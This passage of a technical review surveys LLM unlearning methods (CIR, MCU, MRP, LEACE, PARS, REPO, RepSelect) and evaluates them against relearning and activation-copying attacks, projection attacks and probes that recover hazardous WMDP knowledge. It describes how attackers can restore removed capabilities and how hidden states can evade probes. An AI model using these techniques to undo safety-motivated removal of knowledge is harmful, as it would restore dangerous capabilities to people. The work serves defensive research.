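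The argument depends on $\rho_k$ being close to 1 in dominant directions and close to 0 in minor ones. Xiao and colleagues think this is likely because dominant directions encode topic and syntax while minor ones encode details of particular examples, but they report no measurements of $\rho_k$. However, a feature that is rare in the forget set, and so has low variance, can still be common to every example on one narrow topic. The noise also protects a direction permanently only if $\rho_k$ is exactly zero. At $\rho_k = 0.01$, averaging over 1,600 examples raises the ratio to 4.

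The argument also covers only facts that are missing from the attacker's text. If the text contains a fact, training on that text supplies the details that would otherwise cancel out. Changes in minor directions may therefore resist relearning from related material but not from the forget set itself.

### Filtering the gradients

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) introduced an earlier method based on a similar diagnosis. Making a small Llama model forget "The capital of France is Paris" was found to weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much. The model's activations for the two sentences are nearly the same, so an update computed from one affects the other. Sondej and Yang argue that ordinary unlearning mostly damages such general representations, and that fine-tuning on an attacker's text repairs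 the damage because the text activates the same representations.

For a linear layer with input $a$ and gradient $g$ at its output, the usual weight update is $-\eta\,g\,a^\top$. CIR cleans both vectors before multiplying them:

1. Run the forget text through the model and record $a$ and $g$ at every MLP module.
2. Compute the mean and the leading principal components of each.
3. Subtract from $a$ its component along the mean and then its components along 24 principal components. Do the same for $g$ with 36.
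4. Update the weights with the cleaned vectors, and recompute the components after every epoch.

If $P_a$ and $P_g$ stand for the two cleaning operations, the update is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(P_g\,g)(P_a\,a)^\top$$

For another input $a'$, the output changes by $-\eta\,(P_g g)\,\langle P_a a, a'\rangle$. This is zero if $a'$ lies entirely within the common directions that CIR has removed from $a$, so the update does not affect text whose activations lie only in those directions.

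CIR also fits the linear-layer argument well. Xiao and colleagues point out that, under a standard approximation, relearning reverses a weight change at a speed equal to the variance of the inputs times the mean squared gradient, each along the relevant direction. CIR removes the directions in which either is largest, leaving only changes that relearning should reverse slowly.

Sondej and Yang combined CIR with a new loss, MLP Breaking. With $m$ for an MLP block's current output and $m_o$ for its output in the original model, the version that Xiao and colleagues use is

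$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\sum_{t \in x} \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle m(t), m_o(t)\rangle}{\|m_o(t)\|^2}\right)\right]$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens. The loss reaches zero once each new output is perpendicular to the old one or points away from it. A predecessor called Circuit Breakers did something similar to the whole residual stream but minimised cosine similarity, which a model can lower by adding a large random vector while keeping the old one. Adding a perpendicular vector doesn't change the inner product. Sondej and Yang report that working on MLP outputs improved the trade-off between forgetting and damage by 40%.

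Sondej and Yang also found that a 0.1% rise in the loss on retain text is a warning sign developers can monitor during unlearning. In 50 runs, each followed by the same relearning attack, the attack reversed only forgetting that took place after this rise. They found the threshold by trial and error, so it may differ for other models and attacks, but the result suggests that even slight damage to general performance makes relearning easier.

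Sondej and Yang report that on Llama-3.1-8B, CIR lowered accuracy, measured after relearning, 80 times as much as the best competing method for biology and 30 times as much for cybersecurity. These ratios are large partly because the competing methods lowered it very little. Under the same 0.1% limit as CIR, none of them reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point before any attack, so Sondej and Yang raised the limit for those methods to 3%. CIR took about one to two seconds per fact on a single GPU.

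### Filtering the loss

MCU applies the same idea one stage earlier, before the model computes any gradient. The developer runs the forget set through the original model and computes the mean activation and the leading principal components. With $v_0$ for the mean scaled to length 1, MCU removes $K$ directions from every activation:

$$P_\perp h = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

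It then computes the unlearning loss from what is left. The forget terms of RMU and MLP Breaking become

$$\|P_\perp h - c\,u\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle P_\perp m,\ P_\perp m_o\rangle}{\|P_\perp m_o\|^2}\right)$$

where $c$ and $u$ are RMU's scale and random vector. If $P_\perp$ is an exact projection, the gradient of the RMU term with respect to $h$ is $2P_\perp(h - c\,u)$, which has no component along the removed directions. The gradient of the MLP Breaking term has none either.

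This steers the changes towards minor directions but doesn't fully confine them there. A change to an MLP block's output matrix moves the output only along the gradient, and so only along minor directions. Changes to earlier weights pass through other computations before they reach the output, so they can also move it along dominant directions. Training on the retain set also moves the output. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the weight update may leave the minor subspace, but they found that MCU shifted the changes towards minor components.

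The formula has a small flaw. The principal components are perpendicular to one another, but the mean need not be perpendicular to them. Where they overlap, the formula subtracts the common part twice, so $P_\perp$ isn't a true projection. An implementer can fix this by applying QR decomposition to the mean and the components together.

### How much each filter contributes

Xiao and colleagues tested both filters on Llama-3.1-8B, using cybersecurity and biology questions from WMDP and a set called Years, which asks for the dates of twentieth-century events. They used the same relearning attack as before and tested the model on the fifth of the forget set that the attacker never saw. Accuracy is the average probability the model gave to the correct option, and accuracy after relearning is the highest smoothed value reached during the attack. The relearning gap is accuracy after the attack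 minus accuracy before it. The loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, measures general damage relative to the original model's loss of 1.

| Method | Cyber: unlearned | Cyber: relearned | Cyber: gap | Cyber: WikiText loss | Biology: gap | Years: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.0 | 1.207 | 23.1 | 31.4 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 25.1 | 1.202 | 20.7 | 24.1 |
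| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 22.5 | 1.006 | 19.7 | 6.7 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 11.6 | 1.006 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 28.4 | 1.132 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 26.0 | 1.105 | 28.5 | 20.6 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 | 1.001 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 | 1.001 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

MCU alone helps little. It narrows the gap for MLP Breaking from 28.4 to 26.0 points on the cybersecurity questions, and by only 0.4 points on biology. CIR alone helps far more, and using both gives the best results.

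The WikiText column suggests a reason. Without CIR, accuracy on the forget set came close to chance only after considerable general damage to the models, and MCU hardly reduced that damage. If Sondej and Yang are right, relearning reverses forgetting that comes with such damage, whichever directions the loss favours.

A small gap can also mean that unlearning has ruined the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found a gap of 27 points for RMU, close to Xiao and colleagues' figures. The attacks recovered little from versions whose general behaviour had already collapsed. Such a collapse doesn't explain the result for MLP Breaking with both filters, since the model scored 64.7% on MMLU after unlearning cybersecurity, down from 65.1%.

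The fall in the gap from 17.0 to 5.7 overstates what MCU adds to CIR. The model with CIR alone started from 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, whereas the model with both filters started from 25.9%. About half of the improvement comes from this higher starting point and half from lower accuracy after relearning. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared models with nearly equal accuracy before the attack. Relearning brought cybersecurity accuracy to 38.9% with CIR alone and 32.6% with both filters, and biology accuracy to 29.6% and 25.4%, so MCU contributes about four to six points.

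Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR also helped on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, where it lowered accuracy after relearning by five to nine points on the two WMDP sets. Xiao and colleagues also tried replacing MCU with sharpness-aware training, which favors weights whose loss rises little under small changes. This worked better than MCU on the cybersecurity questions, with a lower accuracy of 28.5% after relearning, but MCU did better on biology and Years.

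The tests are small, with about 41 cybersecurity questions (a fifth of 203) and about 29 biology questions (a fifth of 144), and the tables don't report how much results varied over repeated runs. Fine-tuning may have raised accuracy partly by making the model better at guessing, rather than by restoring its memory. Sondej and Yang examined 28 cybersecurity questions and found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those on which the attack had raised accuracy, but in only 14% of the others.

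### Whether the dominant directions are what matters

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes specifically from avoiding dominant directions by removing other sets of the same number of directions from the loss (32 for cybersecurity and 8 for biology). All the models in the table also used MLP Breaking and CIR.

| Directions removed from the loss | Cyber: unlearned | Cyber: relearned | Biology: unlearned | Biology: relearned |
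|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| Random | 19.9% | 37.6% | 21.6% | 29.7% |
| Next-highest variance after the top set | 19.6% | 36.9% | 22.5% | 29.3% |
| Mean and top components (MCU) | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

Only the top set made a clear difference. But the sets were matched by number of directions, not by how much of the activations' variance they hold. On average, 32 random directions out of 4,096 hold 0.8% of the variance, so removing them barely changes the loss and, as expected, gives the same result as CIR alone.

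The results are less consistent when $K$ varies. For cybersecurity, accuracy after relearning stayed between 31.3% and 33.3% for every $K$ from 2 to 32. For biology, it was 36.7% at $K = 2$, which is worse than with no MCU, and 24.3% at $K = 4$. Leaving out the mean also made biology worse than CIR alone (35.4%) but hardly affected cybersecurity. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the mean contains shared information that relearning recovers easily. Differences of this size on about 29 questions could also be partly noise. If so, the three-point advantage for biology in the table is weak evidence.

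*RepSelect*, the successor to CIR, tested this more cleanly by confining the unlearning update to one band of principal components at a time. Updates to lower-variance bands generally caused more forgetting before the relearning attack, and less of that forgetting was lost afterwards. In one setting, Qwen3.5-9B on the harmful requests in BeaverTails, updates to high-variance bands caused more forgetting at first, but it was less resistant to the attack. A developer who looked only at accuracy before the attack would therefore have chosen the wrong band.

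*RepSelect* also measured which components an attacker's weight changes fall on. In a simulated 50-step attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 components received 34% of the weight change within the components studied. They received 33% to 41% of the change made by four standard unlearning methods, but only about 6% of the change made by *RepSelect*. The same 50 components held 36% of the variance of retain text. When the researchers translated high-variance components into vocabulary, they found common words such as "the" and general terms such as "virus", while low-variance components responded to specialised content. This supports Sondej and Yang's explanation that ordinary unlearning damages what forget and retain text share.

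*RepSelect* shrinks the top components instead of deleting them. It multiplies the part along component $i$ by $\lambda_{min}/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the component's singular value (larger for more prominent directions) and $\lambda_{min}$ is the smallest among the top 512. A component whose singular value is 20 times $\lambda_{min}$ keeps 5% of its strength. This avoids a sharp boundary between directions that unlearning can change and those it can't.

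### An attacker who copies the original activations

The harshest test of MCU so far is the attack described earlier, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's MLP activations. The table also includes the results for biology and for CIR without MCU.

| Method | Cyber: unlearned | Cyber: relearned | Biology: unlearned | Biology: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.2% | 58.6% | 35.1% | 64.7% |
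| MLP Breaking + CIR | 19.1% | 35.8% | 20.5% | 31.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.8% | 28.7% | 23.9% | 28.0% |

This attack wasn't consistently more effective than ordinary relearning, though Xiao and colleagues call it a strictly stronger threat. Against the models with both filters, it reached 28.7% accuracy on cybersecurity, compared with 31.6% for ordinary relearning, and 28.0% on biology, compared with 26.4%.

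This attack pulls activations straight back to their original values, so under the proof's assumptions it should restore minor and dominant directions equally fast. Yet it recovered little on the held-out questions. Either training moves activations more easily in some directions than in others, as in the linear-layer argument, or the attacker restores the minor directions only for the examples in the training text, as expected from the averaging argument. Measuring the recovery ratio separately on the attacker's examples and on the held-out ones would help decide between these explanations.

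The adaptive attack on *RepSelect*, which damps the dominant part of the attacker's own gradient, recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning. This doesn't settle whether *RepSelect* resists such attacks, because damping the dominant part doesn't make the minor part move any faster unless the attacker also raises the learning rate. A stress test should therefore retune the learning rate for each attack and run long enough to show whether accuracy has stopped rising.

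### Whether this conflicts with MRP

Wu and colleagues' MRP deletes top principal components, whereas MCU is designed to leave top components unchanged. These are different sets of vectors, because MRP computes its components only after removing the retain span.

Suppose forget states have variances of 100, 4 and 1 along three perpendicular directions, and retain text uses the first. MRP subtracts the first direction, and the leading component of what remains is the second, with variance 4. MCU with one direction removed agrees with MRP here, because it would also leave the first direction alone and work on the other two.

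MRP and MCU choose differently if the retain text doesn't use the first direction. MRP then starts with the direction of variance 100, which MCU would avoid. MRP's starting directions therefore depend on the retain set. Xiao and colleagues used retain text from the same field as the forget set, such as ordinary biology for hazardous biology. In their WMDP experiments, Wu and colleagues used school questions on language and social science, which may not contain the directions that all biology text shares. Those directions could remain after the subtraction and dominate the starting rows of $Q$. Using retain text from the same field would bring MRP closer to MCU and would probably better protect harmless knowledge in that field.

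MCU changes weights, and the recovery formula describes how fast an attacker's training reverses those changes. The formula doesn't apply to a frozen MRP projection, because relearning can't reverse the projection and has to bypass it. The formula is relevant to MRP only if the attacker can train $Q$ or the developer has folded the projection into the weights. In those cases, rows along dominant directions would probably be the easiest to undo.

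MRP could follow MCU's advice only up to a point. According to *RepSelect*, each low-variance direction carries only a weak forgetting signal, although together they hold most of what is specific to the forget set. MCU can spread its changes over thousands of directions, but MRP deletes only two per request, and deleting two low-variance directions might have too little effect on the answers. MRP could delete many more, but each extra deletion removes something from every text the model processes.

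A developer can check which kind of direction MRP has chosen. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the original hidden states on forget text and $q$ is a row of the trained $Q$, the variance along that row is

$$q^\top \Sigma\, q$$

Comparing the variance along the row with the variances of the principal components shows whether the row is dominant or minor. The check should use the trained rows, not the initial ones. It doesn't measure how much of the forgotten knowledge lies along the row, because a high-variance direction can contain none of that knowledge and a low-variance one can contain enough to reveal the answer.

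## Removing what a probe can still read

Researchers train probes on hidden states to test whether the states still carry knowledge the model was meant to forget. Some researchers then change the hidden states until the probes fail. For the simplest probes, a formula gives a change that is guaranteed to make them fail.

### A guarantee against linear probes

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) studies how to remove a single concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes, from hidden states. A linear probe predicts the concept's label by computing a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries for each possible label. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the hidden states have the same average for every label. This holds for cross-entropy and any other convex loss.

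Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible in mean squared distance:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,\big(h - \mathbb{E}[h]\big)$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the hidden states, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. The matrix $\Pi$ projects orthogonally onto the span of $W\Sigma_{hZ}$, where $\Sigma_{hZ}$ contains the covariances between the entries of $h$ and the labels. With $k$ labels, LEACE deletes at most $k - 1$ directions.

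For example, let the hidden state be $(y + e,\ y)$, where $e$ is 1 for one label and −1 for the other, and $y$ is independent of the label and averages zero. The average hidden states for the two labels differ only in the first entry. An orthogonal projection that deletes this entry gives $(0, y)$, which removes a copy of $y$ along with $e$. LEACE gives $(y, y)$, which removes only $e$. LEACE is also a projection with no inverse, but it isn't symmetric, so it doesn't have the form $I - Q^\top Q$ that MRP uses. To remove 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, an older language model, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while the iterative algorithm from *Null It Out* deleted 360 and a probe could still do better than guessing.

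LEACE's guarantee does not extend to nonlinear probes. Suppose an entry in the hidden state is 0 when the answer is no, and 1 or −1 equally often when the answer is yes. The entry averages zero in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing, but its absolute value gives the answer, and two neurons in the next MLP block can compute it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is intractable unless we know in detail how the data were generated, because a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form.

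Some linear scores also remain informative. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a score can have the same average for positive and negative examples and still rank them usefully. For example, if a score is 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four positive examples and 0 for every negative one, both groups average zero, but a positive example outranks a negative one 75% of the time.

A variant that uses each example's true label can even add information about the label. EleutherAI's post *Oracle LEACE* warns against training deep networks on this variant's output. For example, if an entry is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.5 for one label and 0.25 for the other, shifting each group to a common average produces four distinct values, each of which identifies the label.

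The guarantee also depends on the weights staying fixed, because LEACE uses the averages and covariances that the current weights produce. After fine-tuning, the old formula may no longer make the averages equal. A developer could recompute it during training, but Belrose and colleagues leave open whether the optimiser would then learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

Even with fixed weights, later layers can recompute a concept that LEACE has removed. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply it at every layer in order, fitting each edit to the hidden states produced after the earlier layers have been edited. When they removed part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B this way, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

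For factual knowledge, the harder problem is choosing the label. A free-form answer can contain any token, and LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions in its hidden states. An eraser that treated every token as a label could delete the entire hidden state.

### What the output can fail to show

How much can a hidden state contain while the model's output reveals nothing? Reisizadeh and colleagues address this with a theorem about the insensitive directions defined earlier, along which a hidden state can move while all token scores shift by almost the same amount. For such a direction $v$, they write the hidden state as

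$$h = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi$$

Here $r_0$ is the average hidden state, $\mu_S$ is a signal that depends on the sensitive information $S$, $\zeta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$, and $\xi$ is everything perpendicular to $v$. If $Z$ is the next token and $C$ the text so far, then

$$I(S;h) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

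$N$ is entropy power, which for a Gaussian signal equals its variance. Suppose the signal is Gaussian with three times the noise variance. The hidden state then contains at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 3) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

about $S$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the second bound is zero as well, so the output leaks nothing. With 1,023 times the noise variance, the hidden state would contain at least five bits and the output would still leak nothing. The first bound depends on the layers that compute the hidden state and the second on the output matrix, so a developer can lower one without lowering the other.

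The mathematics fits real models less well than this suggests. If $S$ is the choice between 1948 and 1949, $\mu_S$ takes only two values, so its entropy power is zero and the first bound is trivial. The theorem also requires the noise to be independent of the text so far, but a model computes its hidden state deterministically from that text. The text therefore determines the hidden state, and the next token can't add anything about $S$. This makes $I(S;Z\mid C)$ zero for every such model, including one that has unlearned nothing.

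The main point holds without the theorem, because it follows from the definition of an insensitive direction. Whether unlearning leaves knowledge in such directions is an empirical question.

### Probes that write out the answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues train a separate generative probe at each layer. They initialize each probe as a copy of the unlearned model's output matrix, then train it to predict the correct answer's tokens from that layer's hidden states while keeping the model fixed. They train the probe on 80% of the forget questions and score its answers to the other 20%.

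They probed a small Llama model on TOFU, LLaMA2-7B on MUSE's news articles, and Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions, which they rewrote to require free-form answers. The unlearning methods included NPO, its simplified version SimNPO, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and RMU.

- On TOFU, almost every method left more recoverable information in the hidden states than in the model's own answers.
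- On MUSE, most methods had nearly stopped the model from reciting the articles, but probes at several layers still recovered a significant amount of the text. For factual questions about the news, probes at the final layers also did better than the models' own output.
- On WMDP, the models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO revealed almost nothing in their answers, according to a language model that graded them. Probes recovered substantial hazardous content from the same models.

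Results for RMU can depend heavily on the type of probe. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP, at 31.2% compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, and it also did well against linear probes that pick one of the four options. But generative probes recovered more from RMU than from SimNPO or NPO.

A copy of the output matrix is a linear probe, with one weighted sum for each token in the vocabulary, so this doesn't show that the knowledge was nonlinear. The difference is the task. A generative probe predicts the words of the answer and reads a new hidden state after each word it writes. It is also large, with about 131 million weights in LLaMA2-7B.

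*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that linear probes could also recover classes that image classifiers seemed to have forgotten. The unlearning methods had mainly changed the final layer's weights and left the features below it in place.

### Does the probe read the facts or learn them?

A probe with so many weights can learn a good deal from its own training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this capacity by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label. The model could not have learned these labels in training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. The table compares this control task with part-of-speech tagging, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model.

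| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform about equally well except in the control column. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes with a large difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this criterion penalises a probe for being able to memorise, and that simple probes are more likely to miss what a model has learned. This objection is strong for unlearning, since an attacker can use any probe that works.

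Testing on held-out questions, as Reisizadeh and colleagues do, stops a probe from memorising the test answers but not from inferring them. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so with a random split the probe trains on about 16 of them, which may make the others easier to infer. The model may also have learned related facts from elsewhere. One MUSE question is when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models unlearned with three different methods gave wrong years, while the probes at layer 28 all gave the correct one, 2005. But the couple also entered their civil partnership in 2005, which a model might well have learned without seeing the article.

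Training the same probe on a reference model that never saw the forgotten data would settle whether the probe is reading surviving knowledge. Its performance there would come only from guessing, inference and the probe's own training, so only better performance on the unlearned model would be evidence that knowledge survives. With this baseline, researchers can use probes as powerful as they like. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such comparison, although it would be easy to run on TOFU because its questions are about invented authors.

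*TULIP* (2026) describes a check that needs no probe training. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer of a model that knows the forget set, inserts it into a second model trained only on the retain set, and lets the second model's remaining layers finish the computation. Those layers never learned the facts in the forget set, so if they output the correct token, the inserted hidden state must already have determined it. The same check would work on an unlearned model if the two models still represent information in compatible ways. If they don't, a wrong token would be little evidence that the information is gone.

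### Training the model against its probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues' own unlearning method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), uses the generative probes during training. With $M$ for a set of layers and $\phi_\ell$ for the weights of the probe at layer $\ell$, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta\left[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\min_{\phi_\ell}\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)}_{probe}(\theta, \phi_\ell)\right]$$

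$\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Each probe learns to reproduce the forget text from the current hidden states, and training then updates the model to raise the best probe's loss. In LLaMA2-7B, the probes are at layers 24, 26, 28 and 30.

The minus sign trains the model to increase the probe's loss, much like gradient ascent, where the loss has no upper limit. Here a fully trained probe limits the loss, because it can always ignore the hidden state and predict the most common tokens. If the probe's training lags behind the model's, that limit no longer holds, and the model can raise the loss by moving information to directions the probe hasn't learned to read. Training the probes also takes extra time and memory. PARS added about two hours to runs that otherwise took one or two hours, and used 15% more memory on MUSE and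 50% more on TOFU.

The table gives the results on TOFU. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that a separate language model classified as implying the correct one. "Best of 64" measures leakage when an attacker samples 64 answers to each question. The relearning attack fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set.

| Method | Forget accuracy | Best of 64 | Forget accuracy after relearning | Retain accuracy |
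|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 84.3 | – | 30.9 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 22.4 | 80.5 | 31.9 | 35.0 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 22.4 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 34.7 |

PARS produced the most forgetting and kept good accuracy on the retain set. But forget accuracy was still 13.0 and best-of-64 leakage fell by only 13% in the table from Reisizadeh and colleagues, which does not support their claims of perfect forgetting and an 82.7% reduction in leakage. PARS also resisted relearning no better than NPO. Forget accuracy after relearning was 20.4 for both, and PARS had the larger relearning gap, 7.4 points against 1.8.

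One test for traces of training data measures how probable a model finds the forget text compared with other possible continuations, and Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower scores as better. PARS scored −104.6, while the original model scored −1.8 and the other methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3. A model that had never seen the text is unlikely to find it that improbable, so an extreme score could itself reveal what the developer had tried to remove. The reference model's score would be a better target than the lowest possible one.

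PARS did better on MUSE. The comparison includes NPO with sharpness-aware training, which was designed to resist relearning. "Recital" measures how much the model's continuation of an article overlaps with the real text, and "facts" is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answers to questions about the news.

| Method | Recital | Recital after relearning | Facts | Facts after relearning | Facts from the retain set |
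|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 | 40.3 |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues state that, compared with sharpness-aware NPO, PARS lowers recital after relearning by 61% and factual recall by 19%, but the scores in their table work out to reductions of 35% and 10%. PARS still does better on both measures, and substantially better on recital.

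It is unclear how much of the relearned text was still in the unlearned models, because the attacker trains on part of the forget set and the researchers measure recovery on the forget set. SimNPO's recital score after the attack was 78.9, well above the original model's 56.3, which suggests that some of the increase is new learning. The factual scores show that none of these methods had removed the news from the model's own answers. Before any attack, PARS still had 63% of the original score, and it had lost about a quarter of the score on the retain set. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test PARS on WMDP, so its effect on hazardous knowledge is unknown.

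### Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless text

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, apply a similar idea to toxic language. Their method, REPO, uses about 24,600 prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation. A small network called a discriminator reads the hidden state of each token after the last layer and estimates whether it comes from a toxic sequence. The discriminator learns to tell the two kinds apart, while the language model learns to make them indistinguishable:

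$$\min_\theta\left[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{retain}(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\min_{\phi}\mathcal{L}_{disc}(\theta,\phi)\right]$$

The retain term keeps the model's token probabilities on harmless text close to the original ones. To train both networks in one pass, the developer inserts a gradient reversal layer between them. This layer leaves the hidden state unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back.

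A PARS probe has to reproduce the forget text, while REPO's discriminator only has to recognise a category. REPO's approach therefore suits toxicity, a property of style and content, better than it would suit a list of facts. The hidden states for hazardous and harmless biology could be indistinguishable by category and still contain the individual answers.

In GPT-2 Small, REPO lowered toxicity on prompts designed to provoke it from 0.512 to 0.240 with a linear discriminator, and to 0.191 with a nonlinear, two-layer one. The smaller reduction with the linear discriminator is a practical parallel to LEACE's restriction to linear probes.

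To test relearning, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues fine-tuned each model for three epochs on ten toxic examples. The table gives average toxicity on the provoking prompts, which an automated tool scored from 0 to 1. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model to favour the harmless continuation over the toxic one.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium: before attack | After | Gemma-2B: before attack | After |
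|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | – | 0.486 | – |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |

With REPO, GPT-2 Medium regained 29% of the toxicity it had lost and Gemma-2B regained 15%, compared with 46% and 25% with DPO. But the attack made only three passes over ten examples, which allows at most 30 updates, so the main test provides little evidence of how much a persistent attacker could recover.

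A second attack requires no training. The attacker computes the average difference between the original and edited models' hidden states on toxic text, then projects this direction out at every layer. In GPT-2 Medium, this raised REPO's toxicity to 0.308, slightly more than relearning did, but in Gemma-2B it barely changed the score (0.217). In the smaller model, part of REPO's effect therefore lay along one direction per layer, and the same kind of projection that MRP uses for unlearning could undo it.

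### Why a model can defeat its probes and still relearn

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did not train a new probe on the finished model, so their experiments don't establish how much information about toxicity REPO erased. An older experiment with gradient reversal shows why this check is necessary. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while training an adversary to predict the author's race, a label estimated from location and wording. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data after the network's training had ended, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on unseen tweets.

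The figure was 64.5% without adversarial training, so the training had removed some of the information. Larger adversaries didn't help on this task. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn to predict sentiment. Adversarial training only requires the network to hide the attribute from the current adversary, which is easier than hiding it from a new one trained from scratch.

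Even if a developer defeats every possible probe, fine-tuning could still recover the knowledge from the weights. In the earlier toy example, the yes-or-no neuron has activation $a(x)$ equal to 1 or −1 for question $x$, and it adds $w\,a(x)\,e$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a single weight and $e$ is a fixed direction. If training against probes sets $w$ to zero, and nothing else carries the answers, every probe on the residual stream fails.

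When an attacker fine-tunes this model, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \langle \nabla_h \mathcal{L},\, e\rangle\, a(x)$$

As long as later layers still read $e$ as they did before, every question in the attacker's data pushes $w$ in the same direction, because $a(x)$ already has the correct sign. A few questions are enough to restore $w$, which also restores the answers to all the others.

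A probe on the neuron itself would detect this case. But training could also silence the neuron by shifting its bias. No activation in the model would then contain the answer, though the weights that distinguish yes from no would be unchanged. PARS has another weakness in LLaMA2-7B because it doesn't probe any layer below 24. Earlier layers can still compute the forgotten facts if later ones cancel them before the first probe, and an attacker then only has to weaken the cancellation to recover them.

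## Whether the weights must change too

A developer may therefore have to change the weights as well as the hidden states to make forgetting last. It is hard to tell what knowledge remains in a language model's weights, because nobody can list every passage that taught the model a fact or say what it would know without those passages. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From Dormant to Deleted* by studying image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set.

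### How retained images restore forgotten ones

Siddiqui and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, and then had it unlearn 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane pictures. They picked unusual aeroplanes because a classifier recognises a typical aeroplane even if that picture wasn't in its training data, so unlearning the picture has no measurable effect. A model retrained without the 500 pictures classified just under half of them correctly.

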